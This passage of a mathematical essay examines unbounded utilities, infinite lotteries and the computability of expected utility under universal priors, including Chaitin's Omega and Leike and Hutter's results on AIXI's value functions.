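An agent with a universal prior can't avoid these lotteries by refusing to play them. If an algorithm can generate the prizes, the lottery's expectation is also infinite under m, as it was for the St Petersburg game.

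Russell and Isaacs (2020) give a related argument in *Infinite Prospects*. The St Petersburg gamble is worth more than any prize it can pay. We can describe it as a mixture of its prizes, or as a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. Each copy is better than the corresponding prize, so if dominance holds for infinite mixtures, the gamble is better than itself. Their version of this dominance principle is Countable Independence, which extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's central axiom from finite to infinite mixtures.

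They also describe how an agent can lose money by violating the principle. Lin, who values money linearly, owns a St Petersburg ticket. Someone across town offers her $100 and another such ticket, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for hers. Lin pays $50 for the ride, but on arrival she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the swap whatever the other ticket had won.

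If its utility function is computable, unbounded and never negative, an agent choosing between any two untested inputs is in Lin's position. Once it tests one input, it knows that input's utility is finite, while the other input still has infinite expected utility. So if the agent can see one output before choosing which to keep, it will choose the other, whatever it sees.

The results need these assumptions:

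| Result | Assumption about utilities | Other axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's first | Outcomes each more than twice as good as the last | Antisymmetry, dominance for infinite mixtures |
| Christiano's second | Good and bad outcomes in turn, each more than twice as important as the last | Antisymmetry, dominance over a single outcome |
| Christiano's third | The same, but each exactly twice as important | Transitivity; an even chance of two unequal lotteries ranks between them; a mixture of lotteries all equal to X is equal to X |
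| Russell and Isaacs's | Prospects each at least twice as good as the last | Transitivity, completeness, Countable Independence |

Russell and Isaacs also prove which preferences remain possible. If an agent can compare all prospects and its preferences are transitive, Countable Independence holds exactly when we can represent each outcome by a sequence of bounded numbers. The agent compares prospects by the expected values of their first numbers, and uses later numbers only to break ties. Some outcomes can therefore be infinitely better than others. For example, someone might prefer any increase in the chance of visiting an aquarium to any increase in the chance of visiting a park. But there can be no infinite sequence of outcomes in which each is infinitely better than the last.

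### Giving up an axiom

The most direct way to keep unbounded utilities is to restrict the gambles. Several commenters on Christiano's post suggest allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utilities and the better-behaved infinite games. It compares this to integration, which extends from simple functions to others by taking limits and leaves some functions without an integral. But for an agent with a computable utility and a universal prior, the excluded gambles include every untested input.

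Another option is to give up dominance for infinite mixtures. An agent might treat all infinitely good prospects as equal, or as incomparable. Christiano finds it unsatisfying that such an agent wouldn't care about receiving an extra dollar in every possible world, while one commenter sees no reason to care about more money when the expected amount is already infinite. A different commenter would replace dominance with stochastic dominance, which ranks one prospect above another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of utility and more likely to reach some. For example, a St Petersburg game whose coin lands heads with probability 0.4 is better than the usual one, because long runs of tails are more likely. But slightly reducing a single improbable prize can leave the two games unranked.

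Russell and Isaacs reply that an agent who gives up Countable Independence also loses the usual reasons for accepting the finite version. Both principles stop an agent from choosing a strategy that is sure to turn out worse than another, or from paying to avoid information. Some philosophers treat a person's choices at different times like those of different people and so reject these arguments, but their objection applies equally to finite gambles.

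Even so, Russell and Isaacs are unsure of their own conclusion. They quote the example of a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any nonzero chance of living extra years, provided the number of years is large enough. These preferences seem reasonable to Russell and Isaacs but lead to the same trouble as Lin's. Christiano suggests, more drastically, that someone committed to unbounded utilities should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and build a different theory of preferences between uncertain states of affairs.

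An agent can also accept that it has no preference between some actions. In *Decision Theory Without Finite Standard Expected Value* (2016), Lauwers and Vallentyne combine weak and relative expectations and leave some options incomparable. With a universal prior and a computable, unbounded utility, neither kind of expectation ranks any two untested inputs. Neither input is better under every hypothesis either, since each does better than the other under some hypotheses. If the utility is never negative, relative expectation still ranks every untested input above every tested one. An agent that follows this ranking will try new inputs forever and never repeat one that worked.

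## How computable a bounded expected utility over outputs is

With a bounded utility function, expected utility always exists, but there may be no algorithm that computes it. The simplest case shows why. Coin flips supply a self-delimiting program p, and the agent values whatever p prints. Let u(x) be the utility of output x. A program that never halts has no output, so the agent also needs a default value d for that case. The halting programs have a total weight of Ω, which leaves 1 − Ω for the default:

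E = the sum of 2^(−|p|) · u(output of p) over all halting programs p, plus (1 − Ω) · d.

We can rewrite this as

E = d + the sum of 2^(−|p|) · (u(output of p) − d) over all halting programs p.

A program therefore matters only to the extent that its output is better or worse than no output.

On the toy machine with four programs, adding 1 to the utility of every output reversed a ranking because the implicit default d stayed at 0. If d also rises by 1, every expected utility rises by exactly 1 and no ranking changes. Changing d alone can still change a ranking. Lowering it from 0 to −1 reduces the first action's value from 0.25 to 0, below the second's 0.2.

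### Rice's theorem and the utility of one program

By Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide from a program's text whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions (partial ones included) have the property or none do.

The same reasoning applies to utility. Let v(p) be the utility of p's output, or d if p never halts. Suppose some output x has utility u(x) ≠ d. For any program q, we can write a program q′ that runs q, discards its output and prints x. Then v(q′) is u(x) if q halts and d if it doesn't. An algorithm that computed v(q′) to within a third of the distance between u(x) and d would let us decide whether q halts, which no algorithm can do for every q. So v is computable only if every output has utility d, which makes v constant.

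This holds even if all outputs are equally good, as long as their utility differs from the default. Programs that halt cause no difficulty, since we can run them and look up the utility of what they print.

E is an average of v over all programs. An average can be computable even when its terms are not, so v being uncomputable does not settle whether E is computable.

### Chaitin's Ω as an expected utility

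If every output has utility 1 and the default is 0, E is the probability that a random program halts, which is Ω. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) describes Ω as a compressed version of the halting problem, because its first n bits are enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt.

Let Ωₙ be the number that the first n bits of Ω spell out, so that Ω lies between Ωₙ and Ωₙ + 2^(−n). The procedure is as follows:

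1. Run all programs in parallel, and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts.
2. Stop when the total reaches Ωₙ. This must happen eventually, because Ω is irrational and therefore greater than Ωₙ.
3. Conclude that every program of at most n bits that is still running will never halt. If one did, it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω.

*Notes on random reals* (2012) proves this as a lemma. On the toy machine, Ω is 3/4, or 0.11 in binary. Once programs 0, 110 and 111 have halted, the total is 3/4. If program 10 also halted, the total would be 1, so it never halts.

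No algorithm can compute this E, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Knowing E to 100 decimal places would be enough to decide whether each program of up to 332 bits halts. Barmpalias reports a calculation by Cristian Calude and colleagues that, for a machine of their own design, the first 7780 bits of Ω contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis. Extracting that answer would take unrealistically long. The time until step 2 finishes grows faster than any computable function of n, because a computable bound on that time would let us decide halting without knowing Ω.

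When utility is bounded, an agent can still compute guaranteed bounds on E, as on the toy machine. But if all utilities and the default lie between −8 and 8, the gap between these bounds shrinks towards 16 · (1 − Ω) rather than 0.

### How the default sets the direction of approximation

The literature on Ω doesn't cover utilities with a default, but we can derive the computability of E from the definitions. Suppose u and d are computable and u is bounded. At every stage, we assign utility d to the weight of all programs that have not yet halted. As the computation continues, weight only moves from "no output" to a particular output.

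- If every output is worth at least d, each move raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged, so E is lower semicomputable.
- If every output is worth at most d, each move lowers the estimate or leaves it unchanged, so E is upper semicomputable.
- If some outputs are worth more than d and others less, the estimate can move either way. It still converges, because the weight that has yet to move shrinks to 0. E is therefore limit computable.

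If an agent considers getting no output the worst possible result, this method can only underestimate E, and if the agent prefers getting no output to getting any output, the method can only overestimate E.

On many machines, E is also uncomputable in the first two cases unless every output is worth exactly d. Suppose the universal machine can imitate any other machine M by adding a fixed prefix to M's programs, and suppose some output x is worth more than d while none is worth less. One machine runs a program q and prints x if q halts. With the prefix σ for that machine, the programs σq contribute

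2^(−|σ|) · (u(x) − d) · Ω

to E − d, and the remaining programs contribute an amount that we can approximate from below. If E were computable, subtracting these lower bounds from E − d would give upper bounds on the first contribution that converge to it. We could then compute Ω, which is impossible.

The condition on the machine is necessary. Becher, Figueira and colleagues (2006), in *Randomness and Halting Probabilities*, examine a conjecture "in the spirit of Rice's theorem" that, for every nonempty set X, a machine's probability of printing a member of X is algorithmically random. This probability equals E when members of X have utility 1 and everything else, including no output, has utility 0. An algorithmically random number passes every algorithmic test for patterns in its binary digits, so no algorithm can compute it.

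Becher and colleagues show that the conjecture fails for some machines that give the shortest possible descriptions, up to a constant. They take any such machine and keep a program only if it is shorter than every program already found for the same output. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't change, but each output now has only finitely many programs. If the output 7 is worth 1 and every other output is worth 0, E is a finite sum of powers of 2, so it is rational.

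Even on this machine, no single algorithm computes m(x) for every x. If one did, −log m(x) minus a constant would be an unbounded computable lower bound on K(x), which we have seen cannot exist. For machines that can simulate others by adding a prefix to their programs, the conjecture does hold for every finite nonempty X.

### Outputs on both sides of the default

When some outputs have utility above the default and others below it, the level of E can depend on the choice of universal machine. Take the computable utility that gives even numbers 1 and odd numbers −1, with a default of 0. Let U be a universal machine that can imitate others by adding a prefix to their programs. From U we build three more such machines. In this table, q is a program that halts on U with output x.

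| Machine | What its programs print | Contribution of each q to E, divided by 2^(−\|q\|) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0q prints x; 1q prints the other member of x's pair (0 and 1, 2 and 3, …) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 00q prints x; 1q prints 0 | 3/4 or 1/4 | Lower semicomputable, not computable |
| C | 00q prints x; 1q prints 1 | −1/4 or −3/4 | Upper semicomputable, not computable |

On machine A, the good and bad outputs cancel exactly, so E is computable even though v is not. On machine B, the extra zeros outweigh any bad output from the same q, so if we add both contributions at once, the total can only rise. On machine C the reverse holds, and the total can only fall.

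Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye (2016), in *Differences of halting probabilities*, prove that something similar happens in general. We can write E = d + P − N, where P is the total contribution of outputs better than the default and N is the total loss from worse ones. If both kinds of output exist and the machine can imitate other machines by adding a prefix to their programs, P and N are both algorithmically random and lower semicomputable. As we approximate P and N from below, the ratio of the part of P still missing to the part of N still missing tends to a positive limit r, which doesn't depend on how we approximate them.

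If r is greater than 1, the undiscovered gains exceed the undiscovered losses from some stage on, so every later estimate of E is too low, and E is lower semicomputable and random. If r is less than 1, all estimates are eventually too high, and E is upper semicomputable and random. If r = 1, as with machine A, E is not random.

So one-sided approximation is possible more often than the signs of the utilities suggest. But the theorem doesn't show how to find r or tell when the estimates have settled on one side. An agent that needs one method for valuing many actions can rely only on limit computability.

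### Utilities that are only limit computable

The utility function may itself be uncomputable. Suppose an output is worth 1 if it is an arithmetical sentence that Peano arithmetic can't prove, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can approximate this utility by starting at 1 for every sentence and switching to 0 if it finds a proof. If no proof exists, the search runs forever without establishing that 1 is the final value.

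If such a utility is bounded, E is still limit computable, even though we have to wait for the utilities of outputs to settle as well as for programs to halt. The proof applies the dominated convergence theorem, which lets us exchange a limit and a sum when a single convergent series bounds the sums term by term.

Suppose that u and d lie between −b and b. Let uₛ(x) be the estimate of u(x) at stage s, and replace any estimate outside this range with the nearest endpoint. Let Eₛ be the estimate of E that uses uₛ and the programs that have halted by stage s, with the default for the remaining weight. For any ε > 0:

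1. Choose finitely many halting programs whose total weight is within ε of Ω.
2. Wait until all of them have halted and the estimated utilities of their outputs are, and will remain, within ε of the true values. These programs then cause an error of at most ε in Eₛ.
3. All other halting programs together have a weight of at most ε. Whether or not they have halted yet, each one's value is off by at most 2b, so together they cause an error of at most 2bε.

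The total error is at most (1 + 2b) · ε from that stage on. Since ε can be as small as we like, Eₛ converges to E.

The proof needs the bound b. Suppose that at stage s an algorithm estimates the utility of output s as s³ and the utility of every other output as 0. For each fixed output the estimates converge to 0, so the true expected utility is 0 if d = 0. But m(s) is at least C/s² for some constant C > 0, so the expected value of the stage-s estimates under m is at least C · s, which grows without limit.

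For the utility based on unprovable sentences, Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye also prove that E is lower semicomputable on a machine that can imitate others by adding a prefix, even though the estimates of u fall whenever a proof is found. They show that every computable sequence that converges to this E stays below it from some point on. *The probability of a computable output from a random oracle* (2016) gives a similar result for the probability of printing a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute.

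An uncomputable utility can have a rational expected value. Becher and colleagues prove that, for every machine that gives shortest descriptions up to a constant, there is a limit computable set X such that the machine prints a member of X with rational probability.

### Conditioning on data

An agent that has tested some inputs discards the programs that contradict the results. Let W be the total weight of the programs that return every observed value. The value of a new input k is then

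d + G/W,

where G is the sum of 2^(−|p|) · (u(output of p on k) − d) over those programs that also halt on k. If no output is worth less than d, G and W are both lower semicomputable. But a rise in W lowers the quotient, so one-sided approximation can fail, as Leike showed for prediction with M.

For example, suppose d = 0 and the prior gives equal weights to the only two programs that could fit the data. The first returns the observed values at once and gives k an output of utility 1. The second returns the observed values only after some program i has halted, and gives k an output of utility 0. The value of k is 1 if program i never halts and 1/2 if it does. If the value were lower semicomputable for every i, we could confirm that it is above 3/4 whenever it is 1, and so confirm that program i never halts. Since we can confirm halting by running the program, we could then decide the halting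 problem. Swapping the two utilities gives a value of 0 or 1/2, which by the same argument isn't upper semicomputable.

The quotient is still limit computable. W is positive if any program fits the data, so the quotient of the two convergent estimates converges to the correct value.

Conditioning changes the scores but doesn't make it harder to rank two inputs given the same data. Both have the same W, so the agent only has to compare their values of G.

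### Strict preferences and ties

If two actions have computable expected utilities, an algorithm can confirm when one is strictly better. It computes both values with smaller and smaller margins of error until the two ranges no longer overlap. If the actions are tied, the ranges always overlap, and the algorithm can never rule out a smaller difference.

No algorithm can decide in general whether two actions are tied. Suppose action a has value 0, and action b has value 2^(−t) if program i halts after exactly t steps and 0 if it never halts. We can compute the value of b to within 2^(−n) by running program i for n steps. But b is strictly better than a if program i halts, and the two are tied if it doesn't. Strict preference is therefore a Σ₁ question and a tie is a Π₁ question.

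For limit computable values, both questions move up one level:

- Action a is strictly better than b if there are a margin δ > 0 and a stage such that, at all later stages, the estimate for a exceeds the estimate for b by more than δ. This is a Σ₂ condition.
- The actions are tied if, for every δ > 0 and every stage, there is a later stage at which the estimates differ by less than δ. This is a Π₂ condition.

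Deciding whether two actions are tied can be as hard as any Π₂ question. Suppose action b is certain to print the text of program i. Let the utility of this text be 2^(−t), where t is the first input on which program i never halts, or 0 if it halts on every input. This utility is limit computable, because we can approximate t at each stage by the first input on which the program has not yet halted. An action worth 0 is tied with b exactly when program i halts on every input.

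*Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) builds a theory of preference in which being unable to compare two lotteries differs from being indifferent between them. A statement counts as true only where some observation could verify it. For example, if an agent can measure a number x only to within an interval, it can never confirm that x equals 1. Prasad assumes an agent never has to withdraw a preference when it learns more. This holds for preferences that rest on guaranteed bounds, but an agent that ranks actions by its current estimates of limit computable values may have to reverse its ranking.

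### Computable preferences and Lopez-Wild's theorem

Economists usually start from preferences and derive a utility function. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, do this for choices between bundles of goods in computable quantities, without uncertainty. They call a strict preference computable if an algorithm returns 1 exactly when the first of two bundles is strictly better; otherwise, the algorithm may run forever.

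Richter and Wong prove that a strict preference is computable if and only if it has a computable utility function. Standard constructions of utility require deciding which bundles are tied, which is generally uncomputable. Richter and Wong instead match a list of bundles with the rational numbers between 0 and 1 so that better bundles get larger numbers. The utility of a bundle x is the greatest lower bound of the numbers for listed bundles that are strictly better than x, or 1 if no bundle is better.

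In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (2025), the philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild extends this approach to lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original theorem says that an agent whose preferences satisfy their axioms acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, but it doesn't provide an algorithm for finding that function. Lopez-Wild makes three assumptions:

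- The outcomes form a computable Polish space. Roughly, there is a list of simple outcomes that come arbitrarily close to every outcome, and an algorithm can compute the distances between them. The real numbers are one example. Program outputs together with "no output" are another, if any two different outcomes are at distance 1.
- The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
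- The preferences are continuous. For any lottery with finitely many simple outcomes and rational probabilities, an algorithm can list regions that together contain exactly the lotteries that are strictly better, and likewise for those that are strictly worse.

The third assumption doesn't require the agent to recognise ties. An algorithm can rule out a tie between two lotteries by finding one in a list for the other, but it may never confirm a tie.

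Lopez-Wild proves from these assumptions that the agent maximises the expected value of a computable utility function, and that an algorithm with access to the preferences can compute it. The proof takes two simple lotteries, R and S, with S strictly better, and gives them utilities 0 and 1. A mixture that yields S with probability q and R otherwise then has utility q. The algorithm can narrow down the utility of any lottery between R and S by listing which lotteries are better or worse than such mixtures, so it doesn't need to find an exact tie. Similar comparisons give the utilities of lotteries outside this range.

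Lopez-Wild proves the converse only for computably compact outcome spaces, where an algorithm can take any list of regions that together cover the space and find finitely many that still cover it. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse needs this assumption. But the proof uses compactness only to show that utility is bounded, and then applies a theorem of Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas that the expected value of a bounded computable function is computable from the lottery. The same proof therefore works for any bounded computable utility on any computable Polish space.

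Unbounded utilities violate continuity. Suppose outcome x₀ has utility 0 and, for each n, some outcome xₙ has utility of at least 2n. A lottery that gives xₙ with probability 1/n and x₀ otherwise approaches certainty of x₀ as n grows, but its expected utility stays at least 2.

These results are consistent with the uncomputability of Ω, because an algorithm that computes expected utility from a lottery needs arbitrarily good approximations to that lottery, with known margins of error. We can approximate the universal prior on outputs, but without known margins of error. At each stage of running all programs, we can form a simple lottery that gives each output the weight found so far and assigns the rest to "no output". An agent with computable preferences can compute the expected utility of each of these lotteries to any desired precision. By continuity, these values converge to E, but the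 agent can't tell how far from E they still are.

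## The computability of AIXI's value function

AIXI acts and perceives forever, and each perception consists of an observation and a reward, so its expected utility adds up rewards over time as well as over hypotheses. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), a journal article that combines and corrects two of their 2015 papers, gives the fullest analysis of how far this sum is from being computable. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no algorithm could approximate it.

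### Assumptions

Leike and Hutter make three assumptions:

- Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- The discount factors γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … are non-negative and have a finite sum, and an algorithm can approximate each of them from below.
- There are finitely many actions and finitely many perceptions.

AIXI avoids divergence because the first two assumptions bound the utility. If Γₜ is the sum of the discount factors from step t onwards, the total discounted reward can't exceed Γ₁. With γₜ = 2^(−t), for example, the total is at most 1, and rewards after step 10 add less than 0.001. Bounded rewards would not be enough without the discount, because rewards of 0 and 1 would add up to the number of 1s in the sequence, which we have seen has an infinite expected value under a prior based on program length.

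There are finitely many actions and perceptions, so an algorithm can go through all histories of a given length. The discount factors may be uncomputable. For example, γₜ = 2^(−K(t)) is allowed, because these numbers sum to at most 1 and the estimates of K(t) only fall. A fixed lifetime of m steps is also allowed, with discount factors of 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards.

Given a sequence of actions, an environment ν assigns a probability to every finite string of perceptions. An algorithm must be able to approximate these probabilities from below, and they can't depend on actions the agent takes later. They may form a semimeasure, so the probabilities of a string's one-step continuations can sum to less than the probability of the string itself. Leike and Hutter informally describe this shortfall as the chance that the environment ends, but their proofs don't rely on that interpretation.

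AIXI's beliefs are a weighted average ξ of all such environments, where each environment ν has weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)). Since ξ meets the same conditions as each ν, anything we prove for every ν also holds for AIXI. This depends on how we define an environment. The average would not be lower semicomputable if we required only that an algorithm can approximate from below the probability of the next perception given the history.

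### The levels of Solomonoff's prior

The average ξ is the interactive counterpart of Solomonoff's prior M, and both value functions for AIXI have counterparts among the variants of M. Call the variant that discards every program with a finite output M∞. Leike and Hutter place the variants as follows:

| Prior | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
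| M, normalised | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| M∞ | Π₂ | Δ₃ |
| M∞, normalised | Δ₃ | Δ₃ |

A Δ₃ function is one that an algorithm could approximate if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether any given program halts.

None of these levels can be improved in general. Suppose M were computable. An algorithm could then build a sequence of bits by always choosing a next bit with a conditional probability of at most 0.6. At least one of the two bits has a probability of at most 0.5, so the algorithm can find a suitable bit by approximating the probabilities closely enough. M would give the first t bits a probability of at most 0.6^t, which approaches zero as t grows. But the sequence would be computable, and M gives every prefix of a computable sequence at least some fixed weight w > 0, which is a contradiction.

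The same argument shows that normalised M isn't computable. It isn't lower semicomputable either, because then it would also be computable. Its probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to 1, so subtracting the lower bounds for all the other strings from 1 would give an upper bound for any one string.

The conditional probability M(xy)/M(x) needs a different argument. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, gave a fairly long proof that it isn't lower semicomputable, and the journal article replaces it with a shorter one by Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose that it were lower semicomputable, and build a sequence as follows:

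1. Search for a way to continue the current string after which the probability that the next bit is 1 is above 1/2. Lower bounds are enough to confirm this. The search succeeds because M learns to predict a long run of 1s.
2. Add that continuation, then a 0, and go back to step 1.

The resulting sequence is computable, so by Solomonoff's convergence theorem the probability of the actual next bit tends to 1. But infinitely often the next bit is a 0 whose probability is below 1/2.

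M∞(x) is the limit, as n grows, of the total probability that M assigns to x's continuations by n symbols. This total never increases with n, so M∞(x) < q exactly when, for some n and some rational r < q, the estimated total for n is at most r at every stage. This is a Σ₂ condition, so "M∞(x) ≥ q" is Π₂.

Leike and Hutter define the levels using "greater than q" instead of "at least q". The difference matters at this level because totals that all exceed q can still converge to q. They note that their results also hold under Manlio Valenti's slightly different definition. Here a function f is Π₂-computable if "f(x) ≥ q" is Π₂, or equivalently if "f(x) < q" is Σ₂.

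To show that M∞ need not be limit computable, Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that encodes a Π₂ question in it. We can use the question of whether program n halts on every input. Let pₙ print n + 1 ones and a zero, then run program n on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing another zero each time it halts. The output of pₙ is infinite exactly when program n halts on every input. Given any universal machine U, the new machine treats its programs as follows:

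- The program consisting of n + 1 ones and a zero runs pₙ.
- The program 00p runs p on U.
- The program 01p runs p on U and swaps all zeros and ones in the output.

Programs that begin with 00 or 01 contribute equally to M∞ for the string 1110 and its bitwise complement, 0001. The only other program that can contribute is 1110, which has weight 1/16 and runs p₂. M∞(1110) therefore exceeds M∞(0001) by 1/16 if program 2 halts on every input, and otherwise the two are equal. If an algorithm's estimates of M∞ converged to its true values, we could compare such pairs for every n and eventually settle on the right answer about program n, though we might not know when we had. But deciding whether a program halts on every input is as hard as any Π₂ question, so no algorithm can do it even in this weak sense. Leike and Hutter leave open whether M∞ fails to be limit computable on every universal machine.

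### Recursive and iterative value

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, and let ν(e₁…eₖ) be the probability that its first k perceptions are e₁…eₖ. Let rₖ be the reward in eₖ. The recursive value of the policy is

V = (1/Γ₁) · the sum of γₖ · rₖ · ν(e₁…eₖ) over all k ≥ 1 and all e₁…eₖ.

The iterative value is

W = (1/Γ₁) · the limit, as m grows, of the sum of (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ) · ν(e₁…eₘ) over all e₁…eₘ.

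After a history that ends just before step t, the sums start at step t, the probabilities are conditional on the history, and Γₜ replaces Γ₁. V* and W* are the highest values that any policy attains.

The two formulas weight the same rewards differently. V multiplies the reward at step k by the probability of reaching step k. W multiplies it by the probability of reaching step m, then takes the limit as m goes to infinity. A reward therefore counts towards W only if the history never ends, while V includes every reward the agent receives.

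The recursive value gets its name from an equation that links the value of a history h to the values one step later. If the policy takes action a after h, then

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · the sum over all perceptions e of ν(e | h, a) · (γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V(hae)),

where r is the reward in e. If the environment ends, no further terms appear, but the earlier rewards have already been counted.

Leike and Hutter show the difference with an environment that offers two actions at the first step. Action α pays 1, and the environment then ends. Action β pays a small amount ε, and the environment continues forever without paying anything more. With γₜ = 2^(−t) and ε = 0.01, the values are:

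| First action | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.5 | 0 |
| β | 0.005 | 0.005 |

After α, no history of two or more steps has positive probability, so the sum in W is 0 for every m ≥ 2. An agent that maximises the iterative value therefore chooses β and gives up 99% of the available reward. Reducing ε brings this loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

The environment doesn't have to end at once. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1, and after each step the environment ends with probability 0.01. The recursive value is about 0.99. The iterative value is 0, because the probability that the environment lasts m steps tends to 0 as m grows. Under the iterative value, a guaranteed reward of 0.001 per step is better.

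Leike and Hutter describe the iterative value as conditioning on surviving forever. This is slightly loose, since W doesn't divide by the probability of survival. If an environment gives a reward of 1 at the first step and then continues forever with probability 0.01, W counts 1% of that reward, whereas conditioning would count all of it.

The earlier formula for the expected utility of outputs gave a default value d to any program without an output. V and W differ in the value they use in place of d when a history ends. V uses the reward received so far, and continuing can never be worse than ending there. W uses 0, however much reward the history contained. An algorithm can therefore overestimate W by counting the reward of a history that later turns out to end.

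Hutter originally defined AIXI with the iterative value. It comes naturally from game-playing programs, which search m moves ahead and do better as m grows. In an environment that is a true probability measure, histories continue forever with probability 1, so the iterative value equals the recursive value and either definition works. But ξ is not a measure. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on AIXI treats the iterative value as standard and writes it as V, with W for the recursive value. The journal article and Leike's thesis swap the letters and treat the recursive value as standard, and the article calls it arguably the correct definition.

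### Limit computability of the recursive value

Take a history h that ends just before step t, and let w be the probability that ν gives to its perceptions. Multiplying V*(h) by Γₜ · w removes the division by Γₜ and turns the conditional probabilities into plain ones. Call the result N(h). To approximate it, an algorithm can plan up to a horizon m by working backwards. Set Nₘ(g) = 0 for every history g of m steps, and for a shorter history g, one that ends just before step k, let

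Nₘ(g) = the largest value, over all actions a, of the sum over all perceptions e of [γₖ · r · ν(gae) + Nₘ(gae)].

The assumption that rewards aren't negative has two uses here:

1. For a fixed m, the estimates of γₖ and ν(gae) only rise. Their product with r also rises if r is positive, but it would fall if r were negative. Finite sums and maxima of rising estimates rise too, so Nₘ(h) is lower semicomputable.
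2. Moving the horizon from m to m + 1 adds terms of the form γ · r · ν. If no reward is negative, none of these terms is negative, so Nₘ₊₁(h) ≥ Nₘ(h).

Leike and Hutter state the second use explicitly and leave the first implicit. The two uses together show that an algorithm can increase the horizon and improve its estimates at the same time while its output converges to N(h) from below without ever decreasing, so N(h) is lower semicomputable.

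The divisor Γₜ · w is also lower semicomputable. As its estimate rises, the quotient falls, as it did for conditional M, so the estimates of V*(h) can rise or fall. But they converge if the divisor is positive, so V* is limit computable.

The one-sided bound on N(h) requires the non-negativity assumption, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, but limit computability does not. The dominated convergence argument for outputs also works for any bounded rewards, with the discount factors as the convergent series. Only finitely many histories exist up to any given step, and rewards after a late enough step make almost no difference under any policy.

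If ν is a probability measure and the discount factors and their sum are computable, V* is computable. Because ν's probabilities sum to 1, lower bounds on them also yield upper bounds, as for normalised M. An algorithm can also find a horizon beyond which rewards barely matter. With γₜ = 2^(−t), planning ten steps ahead gives V* to within 0.001, apart from errors in estimating the probabilities. AIXI can't use this method because ξ's probabilities at each step sum to less than 1 by an unknown amount.

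### The level of the iterative value

For the iterative value, let f(m) be the maximum, over all policies, of the total reward from step t to step m, weighted by the probability of the whole history up to m. Then W*(h) is the limit of f(m) as m goes to infinity, divided by Γₜ · w.

An algorithm can approximate f(m) from below for any fixed m, as it can for Nₘ. But f(m) may fall as m grows, even though no reward is negative. In the example with actions α and β, f(1) = 0.5 and f(m) = 0.005 for every m ≥ 2. An estimate of f(m) for any single m is therefore not a reliable guide to the limit.

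The limit does exist. Moving the horizon from m to m + 1 can lower f by a lot, but can raise it by at most γₘ₊₁ · w. So f(m) + Γₘ₊₁ · w never rises as m grows, and since it can't be negative, it converges. Γₘ₊₁ tends to 0, so f(m) converges to the same limit. (Leike and Hutter instead derive the existence of the limit from a theorem that an optimal policy exists.)

Whether W*(h) < q is a Σ₂ question. For q ≤ 0 the answer is no. For q > 0, let T = q · Γₜ · w, so that W*(h) < q exactly when the limit of f(m) is less than T. The proof runs as follows:

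1. Let φ(m, k) be the k-th estimate of f(m) from below, and choose estimates ψ(ℓ) that rise to T but always stay strictly below it. We can ensure this by subtracting 2^(−ℓ) from the ℓ-th estimate of T.
2. Suppose there are numbers ℓ and m₀ such that φ(m, k) < ψ(ℓ) for all m ≥ m₀ and all k. Then f(m) ≤ ψ(ℓ) for all m ≥ m₀, so the limit is at most ψ(ℓ) and therefore less than T.
3. Conversely, suppose the limit is less than T. Some ψ(ℓ) then lies above the limit, and f(m) < ψ(ℓ) from some m₀ onwards. Since φ(m, k) never exceeds f(m), the condition in step 2 holds.

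That condition has the form "there are ℓ and m₀ such that for all m and k …", so it is Σ₂, and W* is Π₂-computable.

The 2015 proof used the opposite inequality. It treated "the limit of f(m) is greater than T" as equivalent to "f(m) is greater than T for arbitrarily large m". The equivalence fails for f(m) = T + 1/m, where every term exceeds T but the limit equals T. Leike's thesis repeats the step. The journal article credits Valenti with finding a problem in the proof, and uses "less than" instead. Its intermediate steps still have a similar gap, since f(m) = T − 1/m is always less than T but its limit isn't. However, its final formula is correct if the estimates ψ(ℓ) stay strictly below T, as they do in step 1. The level of W* is the same in all three versions.

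If the agent plans only up to a fixed step m, there is no limit to take. The iterative value is then f(m) divided by Γₜ · w, and this quotient is limit computable.

With an infinite horizon, W* can fail to be limit computable, as the program pₙ shows. An example is an environment unaffected by the agent's actions. It first outputs a random number i, encoded as i ones and a zero, with reward 0 throughout. The next perception has reward 1. After that every reward is 0, and the environment produces another perception only when program i has halted on the next input. Let γₜ = 2^(−t), and let h be the history up to the point where the agent has just learned i. If program i halts on every input, the history never ends, and W*(h) = 1/2. Otherwise the history ends, the reward of 1 no longer counts, and W*(h) = 0.

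Convergent estimates of W* would again determine whether program i halts on every input, which is impossible. The recursive value V*(h) is 1/2 in both cases, because the agent receives the reward before program i has to halt on anything.

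## The computability of AIXI's choice of action

Let V*(h, a) be the highest value an agent can attain if it takes action a after history h. After every history, an optimal policy chooses an action that maximizes V*(h, a). An algorithm that approximates these values may still fail to find such an action, because two actions can have exactly the same value.

### Exact ties

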